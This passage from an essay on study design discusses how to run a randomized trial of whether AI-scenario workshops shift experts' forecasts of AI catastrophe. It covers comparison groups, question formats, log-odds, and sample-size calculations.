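3. The experts who accept fill in a questionnaire, and fill it in again three weeks later.
4. The researchers pair experts who gave similar estimates, and a computer randomly gives one member of each pair the early date.
5. A few days after the early workshops, everyone answers the same questions again.
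6. Five months later, everyone answers once more, and then the other half attend.

The extra questionnaire at the start is a practice round. People tend to overestimate the probability of a very unlikely event once somebody asks them to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's 2022 tournament. With a practice round, part of that change should happen before the trial begins. The round would also show how much the experts' answers vary over three weeks without any intervention.

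Some experts in the early group will miss the workshop. The researchers should still keep them in that group and ask them to complete the later questionnaires. Dropping them could leave the group with fewer sceptics, the same problem as with the people who left Field's survey partway through.

Volunteers may not be typical of the people on the list, even if they are randomly assigned. When Murphy and colleagues recruited the institute's panel, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18%. Weighting the answers to correct for this did not meaningfully change the panel's overall forecasts. The imbalance might matter more in a trial, since people with ties to effective altruism may react differently to a story about AI, so the team should report the effect separately for them.

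### Four possible comparison groups

In the trial above, the comparison group attends later. Other groups would isolate other causes:

| What the comparison group does | What the difference between the groups measures |
|---|---|
| Attends the same workshop later | Everything about attending, including hours spent thinking about AI |
| Hears a lecture with the same facts | Working through scenarios, beyond learning the facts in them |
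| Reads the same scenarios alone | Discussion, role-play and facilitation |
| Attends a workshop on another subject | The AI content, beyond a day of imagining futures in company |

Having the comparison group attend the workshop later comes closest to testing the organisers' claim. It costs little, and experts may accept random assignment more readily if they all get to attend. But a rise in the attendees' risk estimates could come from almost anything about the day, including a wish to please the hosts.

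A lecture would remove much of this ambiguity, but only if it covered every relevant fact that came up in the workshop. This is difficult when participants bring their own knowledge. For example, an engineer might mention over coffee an unpublished security failure that the lecturer would have no way of knowing about.

The study would need a comparison group that reads the scenario without attending a workshop. If the readers' estimates changed as much as the participants' did, organisers could email people the scenario instead, which would take less of everyone's time.

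A workshop on another subject would test whether practice at imagining disasters makes people expect more of them. The subject has to be remote from AI. A pandemic exercise might start participants thinking about AI-designed viruses, but an exercise on the future of housing probably wouldn't bring AI to mind.

A team that can run only one comparison should compare experts who attend the workshop now with experts who will attend later. If the workshop as a whole has no effect, there is little reason to test which part of it works, except in the unlikely case that two parts cancel each other out. If it does have an effect, a second trial could compare the workshop with a lecture.

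### Hopeful, bleak and mixed scenarios

The freight experts tended to favour investments that had been useful in their assigned future. AI experts might similarly become more worried after a bleak story and less worried after a hopeful one. If a trial used bleak stories in half its workshops and hopeful ones in the other half, and reported only the overall average, these opposite shifts could cancel out and the trial could find no effect.

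With separate groups, the pattern of results would say something about the cause. Suppose that the comparison group's average estimate of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Here are three invented sets of results:

| Hopeful scenarios | Bleak scenarios | Mixed scenarios | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 10% | People move towards the story they worked with |
| 12% | 12% | 12% | Imagining any AI future in detail raises estimates |
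| 10% | 13% | 12% | Only stories of disaster have an effect |

The result in the middle row would resemble what Tetlock found with his political experts. Participants in the mixed group should work through a hopeful and a bleak story in random order, because the most recent one may be easiest to remember.

The stories also have to match in length, detail and the speed of AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel, the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If the bleak story had rapid progress and the hopeful one slow progress, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the ending from the effect of the pace. They should also write several stories of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually gripping plot.

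### What to ask the participants

The main outcome should be the probability experts give to a precisely defined event in the actual world. In the institute's survey, a catastrophe counted only if AI directly caused it and more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end. Experts also estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and their median answer was 62%. A researcher who asked about "an AI disaster" would get answers about both kinds of event, and a workshop could change which kind people had in mind.

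Even careful definitions can confuse people. The panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

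For questions about quantities, the researchers can ask for uncertainty ranges. Murphy and colleagues asked panel members for three values, which they expected the outcome to fall below 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. If a forecaster's ranges are the right width, about half of the real outcomes will fall between her lowest and highest values. A trial with enough of these questions could test whether workshops widen people's ranges and whether the wider ranges are better.

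Some of the questions should have answers within about a year. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and a trial could ask participants to forecast the next annual figure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members to forecast these losses assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. A trial should leave out that assumption, because otherwise the forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

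For events that either happen or don't, a common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and if she really believes 70%, no other answer gives her a better expected score. Prizes for good scores would therefore give participants a reason to report what they believe, whatever the organisers hope to hear. They would do this only for the near-term questions, and good scores on those are only indirect evidence about estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use tournament questions that resolve by 2030 to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

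Participants should also make a choice that involves real money. In the 2022 tournament, people said how they would divide an imaginary $10,000 among different risks. A trial could give each expert $100 to divide among charities that work on AI safety, pandemics and poverty, and then pay the charities. An expert who gives more to AI safety after the workshop may have raised her risk estimate, or she may have learned that the charity is short of money. The trial would therefore still need to ask for probabilities.

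The follow-up some months later helps explain any change. If a vivid story raises estimates because it comes to mind easily, the effect should fade as people forget the details. The effect should last longer if participants have learned a sound argument or noticed a contradiction in their own beliefs. The comparison group must not attend a workshop before the follow-up. AI experts often work in the same places, so the two groups may still talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

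### Question formats that change the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. Answering in percentages, they gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. A workshop seems very unlikely to change estimates by that much.

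The researchers had changed both the format and the examples at once, and commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which change had affected the answers. One thought that people asked for percentages tend to choose numbers between 1 and 99, while another suspected that the examples had lowered the answers because some examples were so improbable. An experiment that showed everyone the same examples and varied only the format would settle this.

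Format probably has some effect on its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than a "1 in 20" chance. Someone with a fixed sense of how big a danger is would then give a lower probability in the 1-in-X format, and the answers in the public survey did change in that direction. But this effect could hardly explain a change by a factor of 600,000.

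An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the format to affect tournament participants less, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, though the public survey can't confirm it, and AI experts do react to some changes of format. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey in which some AI researchers were asked for the year by which an event would have, for example, a 50% chance of happening, while others were asked for the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers on all the prediction questions.

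*Forecasting the Results of Experiments* collected predictions about three economics studies and randomly varied the reference values, the units, the width of the slider, and whether people used a slider or typed their answers. The forecasts were generally robust to these changes, with a partial exception for wider sliders. The format may matter more when people estimate the chance of extinction, because they have much less to guide them than they do with the ordinary quantities in those studies.

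The dispute about the expert panel was over what the question meant. The experts had predicted what percentage of panel members would choose a "rapid" scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chance that progress by 2030 would most closely match that scenario. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference.

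The distinction can matter a good deal. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so her average prediction is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

Another expert gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but thinks the panel will be worse at recognising it, with 80% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't:

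0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

The institute asks experts to predict how other experts will vote in 2030 on whether AI progress was "rapid". It chose this format because researchers can count the votes and reward accurate predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". But these predictions would be a poor main outcome for a workshop trial. Two experts can give the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress twice as likely as the other does. A participant who spent the day with other experts could also change her prediction of their votes without changing her mind about AI.

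A trial should therefore keep both the wording and the answer format fixed. The researchers could also randomly assign half of each group to answer in percentages and half in chances per million. If the workshop seemed to change judgements in only one format, they would have reason to doubt the result. Both formats should allow very small answers, which the ranges in the Harvard poll did not.

### Why log-odds are a fairer scale

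An expert who goes from 1% to 2% and one who goes from 50% to 51% have both moved by one percentage point. But the first now thinks a catastrophe twice as likely, while the second has hardly changed her view. In log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the two changes are very different:

| Before | After | Change in percentage points | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.02 | 0.70 |
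| 50% | 51% | 1 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 2.03 | 0.71 |

The log-odds scale suits a study of changing minds because evidence of a given strength should move people by the same amount on it, wherever they start. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on how strongly it favours one possibility over the other. Suppose two experts learn something that is twice as likely to be true if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. If one starts at 1% and the other at 50%, they should move to about 2% and 67%. Both have doubled their odds, so their log-odds have risen by the same amount.

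Percentage points are still the right scale for measuring expected harm. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, each percentage point of probability adds ten million expected deaths, whatever the starting estimate. The researchers should report results on both scales but decide in advance which one is the main outcome.

An answer of exactly zero has no log-odds. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found that such answers made up between 3% and 6% of the total on four questions about extinction, and that most came from superforecasters. Researchers can replace each zero with a small number, but their choice affects the result. If one person in a group of 108 goes from zero to 1%, and the researchers count zero as 0.1%, the group's average log-odds rise by 0.02. If they count zero as one in a million, the average rises by about 0.09. Asking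 people who answer zero whether they mean less than one in a million would be better than guessing.

### How many experts the trial needs

With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of *s* in their answers, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

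*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*√(2/*n*),

which gives

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *s*² / *d*².

Suppose *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.2, both in log-odds. The formula gives 392 people per group. An effect of 0.2 would raise an expert's estimate from 1% to 1.2%, from 10% to 12%, or from 50% to 55%.

Most of the variation in the final estimates comes from differences that existed before the workshop. If the first and second estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the first accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in the second. Adjusting for the first estimate leaves 19%, which reduces the required sample size from 392 to about 75. A correlation that high is plausible, given how little experts' estimates moved even in long debates. With a correlation of 0.8, the required sample size would be 141.

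People who attend the same workshop also influence each other. A persuasive participant or a poor facilitator can shift the whole table, so ten people in one room provide less information than ten people in separate rooms. For workshops of *m* people, with a correlation of *ρ* between members of the same workshop, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and the trial needs about 108 people per group, or 11 workshops. This assumes that the comparison group also meets in groups of ten. If its members wait for a later workshop instead, just over 90 people per group would be enough.

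| Design | Experts per group |
|---|---|
| Second estimates only | 392 |
| Adjusted for first estimates | 75 |
| Adjusted, with both groups in workshops of ten | 108 |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the spread of 1 is probably too low. If the answers in the AI Impacts survey followed a bell curve in log-odds, the shares of researchers who gave at least 10% and at least 25% would imply a spread of about 1.64. The 108 people needed would then become about 290. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

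Even 108 experts per group would be difficult to get. The number of experts who completed the panel's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves, according to Murphy and colleagues, and by only 4% after that. A trial that lost 23% would have to start with about 140 experts per group, or 280 in all, and the whole panel had 339. The panel paid experts $166.67 for a survey that took the median expert 44 minutes. At that rate, a four-hour workshop would cost about $900 per person, or about $250,000 for all 280, not including facilitators' fees.

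Adding hopeful, bleak and mixed groups requires more participants overall, but comparing the hopeful group with the bleak one could take fewer. If bleak stories raise estimates by 0.2 and hopeful ones lower them by 0.2, the two groups differ by 0.4. Detecting that difference takes about 27 people per group, a quarter as many as detecting a difference of 0.2, and a single organiser might manage that.

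### Why small studies exaggerate

With only 20 experts per group, the standard error would be about 0.14, on the same assumptions and ignoring any influence that people in the same workshop have on each other. An estimate would have to reach 0.27 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction would be too large. About three in ten such studies would find one, and those significant results would average 0.36, almost twice the true effect.

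The other seven studies would report no clear effect, and some would probably never be published. Readers who saw only the significant results would conclude that workshops work about twice as well as they do. This is a reason for some scepticism about the 42-person experiment on cooperation with China, which only just reached significance. With 108 people per group and workshops of ten, significant results would average about 0.22, so the exaggeration would be small.

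Researchers can also produce a significant result by analysing the data in many ways. Suppose a team has five outcomes and four ways of summarising each one, such as the median, the mean, the average log-odds and the share of people above 10%. If the workshop did nothing and the 20 analyses were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Because the analyses overlap, the real figure would be lower, though still far above 5%. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks.

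Preregistration limits this problem. Before collecting any data, the researchers publish their main question, the scale, the treatment of zeros, the number of participants and the planned analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers will know which result the trial was designed to measure. Some journals also provisionally accept a study before its results exist, so a null result is as likely to be published as a dramatic one. The three studies in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* were of this kind, and forecasts were collected for them. Workshop organisers could likewise predict the trial's result beforehand. If they predicted an effect of 0.8 and the trial found 0.1, they couldn't easily claim afterwards that they had expected a small shift.

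### When experts are scarce

Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run ten or so games in which most players worked in AI development or governance. At that pace, a single organiser would need years to run 11 workshops, and AI would change a good deal during that time. Several organisers could finish much sooner by dividing the workshops between them, if they all used the same questionnaire and each randomly assigned workshop dates to the people on their own list.

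The researchers should compare people only with others on the same list and then average the differences. One list might come from an AI safety conference, where the average estimate is 30%, and another from a government department, where it is 5%. If the conference organiser had more places on the early date than the late one, combining the lists would make the early group look more worried before any workshop had started. Comparing people within each list would also show whether the effect varies between organisers, although with two or three workshops each, only large differences would be detectable.

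A crossover design, in which each person takes part in both activities in random order and serves as their own comparison, works less well for a workshop than for a headache pill that wears off by the next day. An expert who has heard a good argument can't be returned to her earlier state of mind. Experts who attended the AI workshop first would therefore carry its effects into the second period, and only those who attended it second would provide a comparison period unaffected by it.

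One way around this is to vary the workshops' subjects instead of their dates. Half the experts could attend a workshop on AI-enabled cybercrime and the other half one on AI and the decline of democracy, and everyone would answer questions about both. Each group would then be the comparison group for the other's subject, so every workshop would provide evidence about two effects, and nobody would need to attend one on an unrelated subject such as housing. But a story about AI-enabled cybercrime may make AI seem more dangerous in general and raise the estimates for democracy too. The measured effect would then be too small, and if both workshops raised every estimate equally, the design would miss the effect completely. Including a few dozen experts who attended neither workshop would help to reveal this.
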